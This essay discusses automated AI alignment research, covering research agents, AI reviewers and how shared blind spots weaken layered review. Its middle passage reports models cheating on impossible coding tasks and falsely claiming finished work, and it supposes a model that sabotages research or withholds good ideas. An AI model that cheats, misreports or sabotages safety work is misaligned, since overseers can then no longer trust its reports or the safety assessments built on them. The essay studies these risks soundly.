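Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds and raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If such a reviewer is reliable, developers could use its verdicts to train better research agents. But both of the agents' papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything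 would have looked just as good.

Carlsmith expects automated empirical research to help with the harder conceptual work. Agents could test ways of using AI to review AI, or measure whether models that behave well on checkable tasks also do so on uncheckable ones. Developers would need to be more cautious if a model were deliberately working against them, because it might sabotage research or hold back good ideas.

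*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety assessments could be badly wrong even without sabotage. Developers can't put a model in a position to do serious harm to see what it does, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and signals from inside the model. If people also train agents by rewarding research that looks right, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal to the model being tested what the test is about.

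Models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of the time. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily.

Adding reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each AI reviewer misses 10% of serious errors. If three reviewers miss errors independently, all three miss only 0.1%. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from blind spots shared by every copy of the model, all three miss about 5%, and so would a hundred copies. Reviewers from different companies might share fewer blind spots, but their models learn from much of the same data.

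Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains hidden errors too. In most sciences, later experiments expose many of these errors, and one such as a mislabeled crystal does little harm in the meantime. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

Researchers could measure part of this risk now by planting errors in sound alignment papers and counting how many of them several AI reviewers all miss. Comparing copies of one model with models from different companies would show how much a varied group of reviewers helps. Some of the errors would have to be subtle, since the concern is mistakes that people also miss.
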